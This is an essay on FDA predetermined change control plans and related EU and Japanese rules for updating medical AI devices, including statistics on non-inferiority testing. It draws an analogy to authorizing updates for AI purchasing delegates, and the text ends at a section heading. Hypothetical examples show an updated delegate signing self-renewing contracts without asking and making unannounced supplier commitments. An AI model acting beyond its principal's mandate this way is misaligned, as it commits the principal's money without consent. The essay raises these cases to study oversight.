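# Predetermined change control plans for medical AI as a model for authorizing updates to AI delegates

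## Background: authorizing a system that will change

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a document in which the maker of a medical device lists changes it expects to make after the device goes on sale and explains how it will test each one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the US, reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the maker can make the listed changes without asking permission each time. These plans are most useful for devices that contain artificial intelligence, because makers can keep improving such devices by retraining the model on new data.

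The problem these plans address also arises outside medicine. Someone evaluates one version of a system, is satisfied with it, and grants it authority. Later, a different version acts under the same grant. The new version may be better on average but behave differently in the cases that mattered to the person who granted the authority.

The same thing happens with AI delegates, which are AI systems that negotiate or transact for a person or organization, called the principal. The principal's mandate states what the delegate may do, within what limits, and when it must ask. Suppose a restaurant owner has an AI delegate buy her produce. Her mandate lets it order from six named suppliers, spend up to $3,000 a week, and negotiate price and delivery, but it must ask her before agreeing to any contract longer than a month. She watches it for a while and it does well. Then the company that supplies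 the delegate replaces the model inside it. The old version treated a weekly order that renews itself as a long contract and asked her first, but the new version treats the same order as a series of short contracts and signs without asking. The wording of her mandate is unchanged, but the delegate now acts on an interpretation she never agreed to.

She has three unattractive options. She can examine every new version herself, which takes time and skill she probably lacks. She can insist on keeping the old version and forgo improvements. Or she can accept every update, in which case her weeks of watching give her little information about the software now spending her money. Device makers and the FDA faced much the same options, and the PCCP is the resulting compromise.

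### How a device reaches the market, and when a change sends it back

Under US law, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, so a program that reads chest X-rays may need the FDA's authorization, just as a ventilator does. To get authorization, the maker files a marketing submission, which is an application to sell a device or a significantly changed version of one.

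The FDA authorizes medical devices by three routes. On the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, which is a device already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for a device that has no predicate but is of low enough risk that general rules, sometimes with special ones for that kind of device, can give reasonable assurance of its safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk class, and the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly instead of by comparison with a predicate.

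A maker may change its device after authorization, but some changes need a new submission first. The notes to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the agency's main guidance on these plans for AI devices, give the legal tests. For a device authorized through the 510(k) or De Novo route, the maker must file again if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it is a major change to the intended use, meaning the purpose for which the FDA authorized the device. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, for which any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement to the original application, with some exceptions. The maker initially decides whether a change needs a submission. If the change is too minor to need one, the maker records it in its own files, and makers of PMA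 devices also list such changes in periodic reports to the agency.

A PCCP covers only changes serious enough that the maker would otherwise have to stop and make a new submission to the FDA. It does not cover small adjustments, which never needed the FDA's permission.

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports 53,315 supplements, or applications to change an approved device, for the 1,678 devices that the FDA had approved by the PMA route up to the end of 2024. That is about 32 per device. (The paper prints the average as 3,177, apparently through a lost decimal point.) The count covers all kinds of PMA devices, so it shows how often approved devices change, not how much the rules burden AI. For AI specifically, the paper reports that authorization of some devices has taken over a year. A maker that could usefully retrain its model every few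 months would still be waiting for a decision on one version when the next was ready.

### Locked models and models that keep learning

A locked model stays as it was when the FDA authorized it, so the same input produces the same kind of output until the maker releases a new version. A continuously learning model keeps changing in use as it takes in new data.

Traditional device regulation assumes the first kind. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, it depends on people using a device in the form that the regulator approved, and a model that changes itself soon differs from the version that was tested. Locking the model prevents this, but its performance can then degrade when it is used with patients or equipment unlike those in its training data, and the data that hospitals collect in the meantime go unused. The paper slightly overstates the old rule by implying that any new data or other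 modification to a locked model would require a new submission. The regulations require one only for changes that meet the tests above.

The FDA guidance makes its own distinction, based on how a change takes effect. In "continuous learning", the software implements changes automatically. In manual modification, at least one step involves human action, review or decision. The guidance covers both, as well as mixtures.

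In practice, locked and continuously learning models differ less than their names suggest. Carvalho and colleagues describe how a maker updates a learning model under a PCCP. The maker checks that new data are good enough, separates them into sets for different purposes, retrains the model, builds a fresh test set from old and new data, and releases the result only if it meets the standards in the plan. The model stays locked between releases, and the plan controls how one locked version replaces another. This is also the more familiar case for an AI delegate, whose supplier replaces one model with another on a particular day. A delegate that adjusted its bargaining after every deal, without releases, would be closer to continuous learning in the FDA's sense. It would also be harder to authorize in advance, because there would be no obvious time to run the tests.

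### From a discussion paper to a statute

The basic idea is older than AI devices. In the FDA webinar *Draft Guidance* (2024), officials pointed to two precedents. A maker that wants to change a device's expiration date generally needs no new 510(k) if it supports the new date with the same methods the FDA saw in the earlier submission. A maker of a laboratory test that the FDA cleared for use with one instrument may add certain other instruments after doing its own risk assessment and checks. In both cases, the FDA approves a method once, and the maker applies it to facts that did not exist at the time of approval.

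The FDA extended this to AI in an April 2019 discussion paper, which introduced the term "predetermined change control plan" and included 18 questions for the public. The agency received many responses. In January 2021 it published an action plan for AI-based medical software, in which it committed to keep developing the approach, but neither document changed the law.

Congress did that on December 29, 2022, in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Its central provision is short. If the FDA has approved or cleared a PCCP, and a change is consistent with that plan, the maker does not need the PMA supplement or new 510(k) that the change would otherwise require. The rest of the section consists largely of conditions:

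- The device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker therefore cannot get an inadequate device onto the market on the strength of repairs it promises to make later.
- The FDA may require labeling that users need as the device changes, notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes themselves.
- If a second maker wants to use a device with a PCCP as its predicate, it must compare its own product with the original version, the one that the FDA reviewed before any update under the plan.

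The last condition matters a good deal for the comparison with AI delegates. A device may have gone through several updates that its maker tested but the FDA never examined individually. For legal purposes, the reference point remains the last version the agency itself reviewed. Without this rule, one maker's unreviewed updates could become the standard for judging another maker's device.

Section 515C applies to all types of devices, with or without AI. Its provisions refer to PMA and 510(k) devices. For De Novo devices, the FDA relies on a different section of the Act and expects to write special controls for each device, which may include requirements for the plan. The FDA described Section 515C in its webinar as "self-executing", meaning that the agency could authorize plans under it without first issuing guidance.

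The statute leaves open what a good plan looks like, so the FDA still issued guidance. It published a draft on April 3, 2023, limited to devices that use machine learning, the branch of AI in which a model improves at a task by training on data. Later that year it joined the British and Canadian regulators in publishing five guiding principles for such plans. The final guidance followed on December 4, 2024. In *Small Change*, a law firm's commentary, Baumhardt (2025) finds it close to the draft. The most visible difference is that it covers AI in general, not only machine learning. It also has a new section on version control, as Al-Faruque (2024) notes in *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control*. The wider scope is somewhat nominal so far, since most of the submissions with PCCPs that the FDA had reviewed were for machine-learning devices and, as the FDA acknowledges,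 it tailored many of the recommendations to them.

Section 515C is law, but the guidance is a set of recommendations, and a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. PCCPs are optional, as officials stressed in a second webinar, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), so a maker can always keep filing a submission for each significant change. Once the FDA accepts a plan, however, it becomes part of the device's marketing authorization, and a maker that uses the plan has to follow it. The FDA does not allow makers to establish a plan through any type of submission on which the agency makes no affirmative decision.

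The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. It is not clear what changed, and there is no sign of a substantive change. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has the same title and docket number as the December text, covers the same three routes and describes a plan with the same three elements. The agency's web page for it lists no revisions. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point to a decision flowchart and appendices of example scenarios, but the December text already had both. One guess is that the FDA updated its references, since the December text took its definition of AI from an October 2023 executive order and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, both from an administration that had since left office. A maker drafting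 a plan today should work from the 2025 version.

A separate guidance for devices in general has moved more slowly. The FDA issued a draft on August 22, 2024, and *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing it among the agency's top priorities for the year ending in September 2026. The FDA seems to have missed that target. On September 8, 2026, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, from the insurer Medmarc, still described the document as a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the priority lists for fiscal 2027 include one final guidance held over from the year before, which may or may not be this one. Section 515C already lets the FDA authorize plans for devices without AI, but makers of those devices still have only draft recommendations to follow.

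Other regulators are taking up the idea. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national agencies try to align their rules, has finalized its own document on PCCPs. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes it as a set of principles for agencies writing their own rules. The document applies only to software, with or without AI, and Medmarc notes that it assumes the developer will keep the original intended use through every planned change.

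### What a plan contains, and what a principal might borrow

A PCCP has three parts. The Description of Modifications lists the changes the maker may make. The Modification Protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It also fixes in advance the acceptance criteria, which are the test results a new version must reach before release. The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

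The maker can release a new version without another FDA review if the Description of Modifications includes the change and the maker follows the Modification Protocol. If either condition isn't met, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker usually has to file a new submission.

The restaurant owner could similarly give an advance authorization of updates, agreeing before an update exists that specified changes to her delegate may take effect under its current mandate. For example, she might accept any replacement of the underlying model, provided that the new version still stops to ask her about self-renewing orders in every one of a fixed set of trial negotiations. No update could change her $3,000 limit or her six suppliers, much as no update can change a device's intended use.

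This approach may not work as well for a principal as it does for the FDA. The agency has staff who can tell a sound test plan from a weak one, and it can take legal action against a maker that ignores its plan. It also deals mostly with devices that do one narrow job, where testers can often compare the output with a known diagnosis. The principal has no such staff or powers, and a negotiation has no known correct result to check against. It is therefore unclear how far she can safely agree, before a new version exists, to let it use the authority she gave to an old one.

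## Which changes can be authorized in advance

A maker writes the Description of Modifications, its list of permitted changes, before it has built any of the new versions. It has to decide which changes to request, and the FDA has to decide which requests it can judge without seeing the results.

### What goes on the list

For each change, the FDA asks the maker to describe how the device's characteristics and performance will differ, explain the reason for the change, and link it to a specific test in the Modification Protocol. The agency recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the maker to verify and validate. In device regulation, verification means checking that the software meets its written specification, and validation means checking that the device does what its users need. The maker should also intend every change to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness,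 so it couldn't list a switch to a cheaper model that it expects to be less safe or effective.

One of the FDA's hypothetical plans covers an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under one entry in the plan, the maker will retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) within a fixed margin of the original version's. A reviewer can see from this entry what the maker will do, what should get better and what must not get much worse. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from an entry that read "improve the alarm algorithm." The example uses letters in place of figures, but a real plan should contain specific criteria whenever possible.

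The FDA wants a short list partly so that it can review the plan efficiently and partly because of its standard of review. To authorize a plan, the agency has to reach its finding on the device with each listed change included, so every extra entry requires a judgment about software that doesn't exist yet. Changes can also combine. If a maker can make or omit five changes independently, its plan allows 32 versions of the device, and the FDA has examined only one. A maker that asks for too much may have to withdraw its plan if it can't resolve the agency's objections during review, but the FDA may still authorize the device.

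### Performance, inputs and subpopulations

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable for a plan, but it doesn't present them as a complete list. A change that is suitable for one device's plan may be too risky for another's, and some changes may not be suitable for any plan.

The simplest type of change improves the device's measured performance at what it already does. The maker retrains the model on new data from the same patient population, using the same type and range of input signal. In one example, software helps a clinician take ultrasound images of the shoulder by highlighting possible abnormalities. The plan allows retraining if both the sensitivity and the specificity (the share of normal cases that the software correctly does not flag) improve significantly. Performance also includes speed, and another hypothetical plan lets the maker speed up a system that highlights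 possible cancers during imaging, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level.

Changes to inputs and compatibility are the next type. The maker might add scanners from other manufacturers that produce the same kind of signal, or support a new operating system. It can also list limited additions to the model's inputs, such as the patient's age. The FDA's example is a program that analyzes images of skin lesions to help primary-care providers with diagnosis. The maker first validated it with one camera. Its plan allows smartphones and tablets whose two-dimensional cameras meet minimum specifications, as long as the program performs well enough on them. When the maker later finds two phones that qualify, it can add them without a new submission. It can't add a thermographic camera, which records heat, because the plan doesn't include that technology.

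The skin-lesion plan also shows that an entry can be specific without naming every future product. The maker defined a class of phones by properties that anyone can check and attached a test to that class, so it didn't have to know in advance which phones it would add. An advance authorization for an AI delegate would need entries of this kind, since a principal can rarely name the model her supplier will be using in two years.

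The remaining type covers certain changes to how the device performs in use, particularly in a subpopulation. Suppose software recommends ventilator settings, but at authorization its maker had too little data on patients with a particular condition. The plan could allow the maker to retrain the model for those patients once it has enough data, with a stated limit on how much the recommended settings may vary.

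Under US rules, a plan may add a new subpopulation only if it already belongs to the population for which the FDA authorized the device. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, overstate what these rules allow when they describe adding a new subpopulation as a slight adaptation of the intended use that a plan may include. In the cancer-imaging example, the maker wants to deploy a model that uses data from patients outside the intended population, so the FDA would require a new submission.

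The plan has to list a new performance claim about a group of patients even if the device is already authorized for them. The shoulder-imaging device covers adults and children from the start. After retraining it on new images, its maker wants to update the labeling to report better performance in a subset of the children. That also needs a new submission, because the plan didn't mention the claim and the FDA hasn't agreed in advance how to test it.

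The restaurant owner's delegate could change in similar ways. It might get better prices on the same orders, learn to read a supplier's new catalog format, or improve at dealing with one of her six suppliers that it used to handle badly. Dealing with a seventh supplier would be a different kind of change, however well the delegate did it, because her mandate names only six.

### Automatic or manual, everywhere or in one place

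The maker also states in the Description of Modifications whether each change will take effect automatically, manually or by a mixture of the two. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set clear limits on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before filing.

The maker must also state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ by hospital or patient, and must describe the conditions that justify any local changes. The ventilator maker tunes its model to individual sites and installs each retrained version only where it applies, so two hospitals with the same product can get different recommendations for similar patients. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) distinguishes this variation between copies from variation over time, in which one system gives different outputs before and after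 an update. A plan that allows local changes produces both kinds of variation, and a test of the copy at one hospital becomes weaker evidence about the copy at another.

This matters even more for AI delegates, because a supplier could tune each customer's delegate to that customer's past deals, making every copy different. A good test result for the supplier's standard version would then be weaker evidence that the restaurant owner's delegate works well.

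Finally, the maker states how often it expects to update the device. This can range from once a year or less, with the device locked between updates, to continuous adaptation to new data during use. More frequent updates leave less time to learn from experience with each version. A hospital has a year to observe how a model behaves if its maker updates it annually, but a model updated every week may be replaced before the hospital has learned much about it.

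### Why the intended use stays fixed

Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Section 515C sets this limit, so the FDA can't waive it. For a 510(k) device, the changes must also leave it substantially equivalent to its predicate.

The FDA adds a narrower limit. It believes that changes should generally stay within the device's indications for use, meaning the disease or condition the device addresses and the patients it is for. A device can keep the same general purpose while its indications change, for example if the maker of an imaging aid for shoulders wants to offer it for knees. The agency excludes most such changes because it would find it difficult to assess in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective. It allows for exceptions, such as specifying that the device may work with an additional device or component.

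The FDA doesn't explain this difficulty further, but its examples suggest a reason. When a maker retrains a model for the same task, the agency already knows which patients matter, what counts as a correct answer and what happens when the device is wrong, so it only needs a test to show how the new version performs. A new indication can change all three, so the agency would have to approve a test before knowing what the test should measure.

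The purpose of a system can also matter more than the technology in it. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, imagine two products built on the same large language model. One drafts letters and clinical notes for a clinician to check. The other asks patients about their symptoms and advises them on how urgently they need care. Under EU law, the drafting tool probably isn't a medical device, but the symptom checker probably is, and a high-risk one. Their makers also need different evidence, mainly that the drafting tool's text is accurate and that the symptom checker recognizes emergencies and passes those patients on to someone who can help.

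A fixed purpose is only useful if people can agree on what it is. Khan and Saeed examine this problem using the example of a program that reads head scans and moves patients with suspected brain bleeds up the radiologist's list. Its maker calls it a workflow tool because it issues no diagnosis and a radiologist still reads every scan. On a formal interpretation, the maker's description settles the purpose. On a functional interpretation, which Khan and Saeed prefer, the purpose also depends on how the program can foreseeably influence decisions about individual patients. For example, a radiologist may read a scan too late if the program wrongly leaves it at the bottom of the list.

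Khan and Saeed's distinction between formal and functional interpretations concerns which software counts as a medical device in Europe, not what a PCCP may contain, but it closely fits the restaurant owner's case. Her new delegate signs self-renewing orders that the old one would have brought to her. On a formal interpretation, the update left her mandate unchanged because its wording is the same, while on a functional interpretation, it gave the delegate authority to make commitments that she used to approve herself. To prevent updates from changing the delegate's authority in this way, she has to describe the mandate partly in terms of what the delegate does in particular situations.

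### When a device gains a new ability

The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices that have authorized plans. For each device, it contrasts an update that fits the plan with others that don't. Three of the devices are particularly relevant to AI delegates.

The intensive-care monitor reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of instability. The maker can release a new version if it retrains the model as planned, false alarms fall significantly, and sensitivity stays within the margin. If instead the retrained model has the same false-alarm rate and sensitivity as before, but the maker notices that it can now also predict instability before it begins, the FDA would require a new submission to add this to the indications for use. The plan contains no methods for analyzing or measuring how well the device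 predicts a future state.

This version would also have failed to reduce false alarms, which was the plan's purpose. The FDA, however, bases its answer on the new ability, which the old test wouldn't be enough to assess. Staff are meant to act at once on an alarm at the onset of instability, and they can check it against the patient in front of them. A prediction concerns someone who may still look well, so staff would need to know how far ahead the device can predict a crisis and how often the predicted crisis never comes. A test of detection at onset doesn't measure either.

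The maker of the skin-lesion program wants to change who uses it by releasing a version for patients. This version would analyze a lesion much as the current one does and direct patients to a dermatologist if it looks suspicious. The FDA would again require a new submission, because the change introduces many risks that the plan didn't consider. Even if the analysis is as accurate as before, a patient at home may have nothing else to go on, while a primary-care provider can combine the program's output with an examination and the patient's history. False reassurance, which Khan and Saeed list as a danger of patient-facing chatbots, seems to be a risk here too.

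The last device checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves likely cases up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the maker retrain it for higher sensitivity and make it work with more X-ray machines. Instead, the maker uses the same database to train a model that detects pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. The new model is as sensitive and specific for pneumothorax as the existing one is for misplaced tubes, and the maker wants to run the two side by side. The FDA would require a new submission because the plan doesn't mention detecting pneumothorax.

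This is the clearest of the three examples because the new function uses the same sort of images, serves the same radiologists and scores equally well. But the scores are for different tasks. Missing a collapsed lung has different consequences from missing a misplaced tube, so a miss rate that is acceptable for one may not be for the other. The two functions also share a queue. Moving up an X-ray with a suspected collapsed lung delays others, possibly including some with misplaced tubes, and separate accuracy figures for the two models wouldn't show that delay.

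A new ability can therefore fall outside a plan even when the device's measured performance is as good as before. Test results support a new version only for the tasks they cover, so good results on the old tasks don't justify trusting the device with a new one.

In each example, the maker wants to offer the new ability to users, by changing the label, the audience or the functions it switches on. The FDA doesn't discuss a model that acquires an ability its maker neither advertises nor uses. This may not matter much for a narrow device. If the feeding-tube reader can only produce flags about feeding tubes, it can't alert the radiologist to a collapsed lung, even if its model has learned to detect one.

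An AI delegate may start using a new ability without anyone adding a feature, because it acts through language and can take many different actions with the same few tools. Suppose an update makes the restaurant owner's delegate better at planning ahead. It might begin promising one supplier next month's business in return for a discount today. The delegate's provider never added a feature for promising future orders and may not know that the delegate can do it. A device maker can usually tell when it is about to offer something new, which is when the FDA's rule takes effect, but the restaurant owner may learn of the new ability only from the deals her delegate makes. She would need to list the kinds of commitment it may make and treat any other kind as unauthorized, whether or not anyone has announced a new ability.

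### The European rule and its missing detail

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea well beyond medicine. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or prioritizing emergency calls. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

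Under Article 43(4), the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not treat a change as substantial if the provider determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Carvalho and colleagues note that the provider should also describe the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. These two descriptions roughly correspond to a Description of Modifications and a Modification Protocol.

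Ferrario and Hatherley interpret the European rule as a test of identity, which determines whether a changed system still counts as the one that was assessed. A principal needs to know much the same thing about her delegate after an update. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that developers could voluntarily adopt the Act's approach for systems that aren't high-risk. A delegate that buys vegetables would be one of these, since Annex III doesn't cover ordinary purchasing, but one that screens job applicants would generally have to comply.

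The European limit on changes of purpose is less clear than the American one. González and colleagues report that both systems exclude changes to the intended use from advance approval. But as Ferrario and Hatherley read the European definition, a change is substantial only if it was unforeseen, even if it alters the purpose. A provider might therefore argue that a change of purpose isn't substantial because it was planned from the beginning. That argument would be hard to defend, because a conformity assessment covers a system with a particular purpose. In the United States, Section 515C rules it out.

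The main criticism, made by Khan and Saeed, is that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A provider can't tell from the Act whether it could simply write that it will retrain its model periodically on new hospital data, or whether it must also name the data sources, the tests and the minimum results. Carvalho and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2025, though they went too far in writing that there is no clear definition of a substantial change. The Act has a definition, but providers don't know which changes meet it in practice. Article 96 requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on the subject, and in September 2026 Khan and Saeed still described their interpretation as provisional until standards arrive.

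They would provisionally treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. Taken literally, this rule would leave little of the exemption, because providers usually retrain a model to alter its performance. The rule makes more sense if it applies only to changes beyond the range the provider described in advance.

The uncertainty matters because reassessment can be slow. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 count in which only seven of 35 notified bodies, the organizations that assess medical devices in the EU, were offering audits within a year. A provider that doesn't know whether its retrained model needs a new assessment may keep the old model in use. Makers of medical devices face more uncertainty because the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation also applies to them and, as Khan and Saeed explain,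 has no direct equivalent of substantial modification.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. The rules for devices could still change before then. Khan and Saeed note that the amendment allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

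### Joint principles and Japan's scheme

The principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators published together in 2023 are much more general than the FDA's guidance. Khan and Saeed summarize them as requiring planned changes to be clearly defined, verifiable, risk-based and consistent with the device's original intended purpose, although the principles aren't binding. The principles add little to the guidance about which changes to list, but they show that the three regulators agree on keeping the intended purpose fixed.

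Japan has had its own scheme since 2020, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice). The authorities first confirm a maker's plan for future changes. When the maker is ready to make one of them, it notifies the authorities instead of applying for another approval. An American maker with a PCCP only has to document such a change in its own quality records, so the FDA might not learn of it until the maker's next submission.

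## How each new version is tested, and how small losses add up

After the FDA authorizes a plan, the maker decides whether each new version is good enough to release, and usually wants to release it. The Modification Protocol limits the maker's freedom by fixing the data, tests and acceptance criteria before the version exists. The FDA expects the maker to produce the evidence it would have had to submit without a plan, and to keep that evidence in its own records.

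### The four components of the protocol

The protocol has four components: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The FDA recommends that the maker address all four for every change on its list.

Under data management, the maker explains how it will collect new cases, from which patients and hospitals, and how it will decide the correct answer for each case, which the FDA calls the reference standard. For the feeding-tube reader, the reference standard might be the joint judgment of several radiologists. The maker would then state how many radiologists take part, their qualifications, what information they see and how it settles their disagreements.

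The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard are independent of the device's errors. Suppose the radiologists and the program tend to overlook the same hard-to-see tubes. The maker would record those X-rays as normal, the program's misses would count as correct, and its measured sensitivity would be too high.

A maker that plans to retrain its software states which parts it may change, why, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a set date, or signs that patients or equipment have changed. As González and colleagues explain, a model that continues training only on new cases can lose much of what it learned from the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training again on all the data would avoid this, but the maker may have had to give up some of the old data under privacy law, or may find the computation too expensive. A hospital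 with an older scanner could then get worse results from a version that does better elsewhere, and the maker would notice only if its tests included images from older scanners.

Performance evaluation covers the study design, measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests. The FDA wants the maker to test the whole device, including specifications that the change wasn't meant to affect, and to compare the new version with the original and the most recent one. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the version. The maker may repeat the test if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable, since a corrupted file can make a test fail, but it also gives a maker with a disappointing result a reason to look for a fault in the test.

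González and colleagues say that neither the FDA nor the EU AI Act makes clear what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. For example, a new version may detect more disease than the old one in one group of patients and less in another. González and colleagues want the maker to decide before approval how to judge such cases, by listing its measures, stating the weight of each, and setting the threshold beyond which a change in performance is substantial.

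The last component, update procedures, covers how the maker will install a new version, tell users about it and watch how it performs.

The FDA suggests using a traceability table to connect these components to the Description of Modifications, with a row for each change and a column for each component. The three changes in its sample table share one update procedure, and two share a method of data management, but each has its own retraining method and performance test. A reviewer can see from such a table whether any change lacks a test. A table for the intensive-care monitor would have had no row for its new ability to predict instability.

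### Why the test data stay separate

Developers divide their data into three sets. They train the model on the training data, use the tuning data to choose between settings, and use the test data to measure how well it performs. The FDA wants makers to sequester the test data, meaning that nobody has access to them for developing the model.

Without this separation, a model could score well by memorizing the test cases, and its score would be little help in predicting how it would handle new patients. Less obvious leaks have a similar effect. If one of a patient's scans is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model may recognize the patient instead of the disease. And if developers see which test cases the model got wrong, they can fix those errors without making the model better in general. A provider that trained its delegate on the restaurant owner's trial negotiations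 would spoil her test in the same way.

The FDA therefore asks how, from the start of data collection, the maker will protect the test set and prevent anyone from adding or deleting cases to influence a result. It also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, because a test set can stop resembling current patients. Replacing the test set makes scores harder to compare, since a new version may score higher only because the new cases are easier. The maker can avoid this by running both the original and new versions on the new cases, but it must then keep the original working for as long as the plan is in use.

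### How the Impact Assessment ties risks to tests

In the Impact Assessment, the maker explains how the tests in the protocol address the risks of each planned change.

An update could reduce the intensive-care monitor's false alarms by making it sound the alarm less often, but the monitor would then also miss more patients in real danger. The plan's limit on lost sensitivity tests for this risk. The monitor could also improve for most patients but get worse for a small group. An average over all patients might not show this, so the maker would need a separate result for that group. If the Impact Assessment names a risk that no test in the protocol would detect, the maker should either add a test or drop the change.

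The FDA wants the maker to test each change separately by comparing the original device with a version that has only that change. The maker then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination. The feeding-tube plan lets the maker retrain the model and add support for new X-ray machines. Each change could be safe alone. But if the maker adds the new machines and later retrains the model using only images from the old ones, the model might improve on the old machines and get worse on the new ones. To catch this, the maker would have to test every retrained version on images from all the machines the device supports by then.

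### The non-inferiority rule

A change that improves one measure can make another slightly worse, so a plan has to set a limit on how much loss is acceptable. It can't require proof of no loss, because every test uses a limited number of cases and leaves some uncertainty. The limit is usually set as a non-inferiority margin.

Let p₀ be the sensitivity measured for the original version, p₁ the sensitivity measured for the new version, and M the margin. The new version passes if

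(p₁ − p₀) − 1.645 × SE > −M

The left side is the lower confidence bound for the difference. SE is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one test to another by chance. With two independent samples containing n₀ and n₁ positive cases (patients who have the condition),

SE = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁]

Using 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% bound, so a new version whose true loss is exactly M has about a 5% chance of passing.

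Suppose the original version has a measured sensitivity of 90%, the new version has 89.5%, and the margin is 3 percentage points. With 1,000 positive cases in each sample, the standard error is about 1.36 points and the lower bound is about −2.7 points, which is above −3, so the new version passes. With 400 positive cases in each sample, the standard error is about 2.14 points, the lower bound is about −4.0 points, and the new version fails. The measured loss is half a point both times, but the smaller test can't rule out a loss of more than 3 points.

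Passing doesn't show that the new version is as good as the original. In the larger test, the results are compatible with a loss of 2.7 points, or 27 more missed cases per 1,000 patients with the condition. Whether that would be tolerable depends on what happens to patients whose cases the device misses, which is why the FDA asks what clinical considerations the maker used to set its criteria.

The rule also holds back some good updates. A new version that is as sensitive as the original would pass this test about 72% of the time with 1,000 positive cases per sample, and about 41% of the time with 400. A version that is 3 points less sensitive would pass about 5% of the time at either size. The main drawback of a small test set is therefore that the maker has to delay more good updates.

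Running both versions on the same patients can reduce this burden. Suppose that, among 400 positive cases, the new version misses 12 that the original caught and catches 10 that the original missed. The difference is again half a point, but the versions agree on the other 378 cases, so chance affects the comparison less. The lower bound rises to about −2.4 points, and the new version passes.

### Ten updates, each slightly worse

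The rule above controls one update. Over a series, the result depends on which version the maker uses for comparison.

Suppose the maker compares each new version with the one before it and allows the device's sensitivity to fall by up to 3 percentage points each time. After ten updates, sensitivity could have fallen from 90% to 60%, although every update met the criterion. If the maker instead compares every version with the original, the total allowed loss stays at 3 points however many updates it releases.

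A loss of 30 points is unlikely, because a version that is nearly 3 points worse than its predecessor would usually fail. But with 1,000 positive cases per sample, a version that is truly one point worse would pass about 43% of the time. Ten such releases would add up to a 10-point loss, and the maker might never see an alarming result.

The FDA's plan for the intensive-care monitor prevents this build-up, because the maker compares sensitivity with the original device.

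Comparing each new version only with the original doesn't protect improvements. If the fifth version reaches a sensitivity of 96%, a sixth version with 88% might still pass against an original with 90%. Doctors who had come to rely on the fifth version would see an 8-point drop. This is a good reason for the FDA's advice to compare each version with the previous one as well. However, a good update could then fail either of two tests by bad luck.

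### Ten chances to pass a bad version

Even with a fixed comparison, a maker can keep testing new versions until one passes. Suppose it develops ten unacceptable versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing its test. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes and reaches patients.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, in which the maker divides the permitted error among the tests. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the maker allows each of the ten versions only a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, which changes 1.645 in the formula to 2.576. The version that passed earlier with a bound of −2.7 points would now have a bound of −4.0 and fail. To pass with the same measured sensitivities, it would need about 1,950 positive cases per sample instead of about 800. With 1,000 cases, a version that is truly as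 good as the original would pass 37% of the time instead of 72%.

The correction also requires the maker to know how many versions it will test. A maker that expects to update its device for many years may not know, and if it assumes a very large number, almost no version will pass.

### A study of gradual decline

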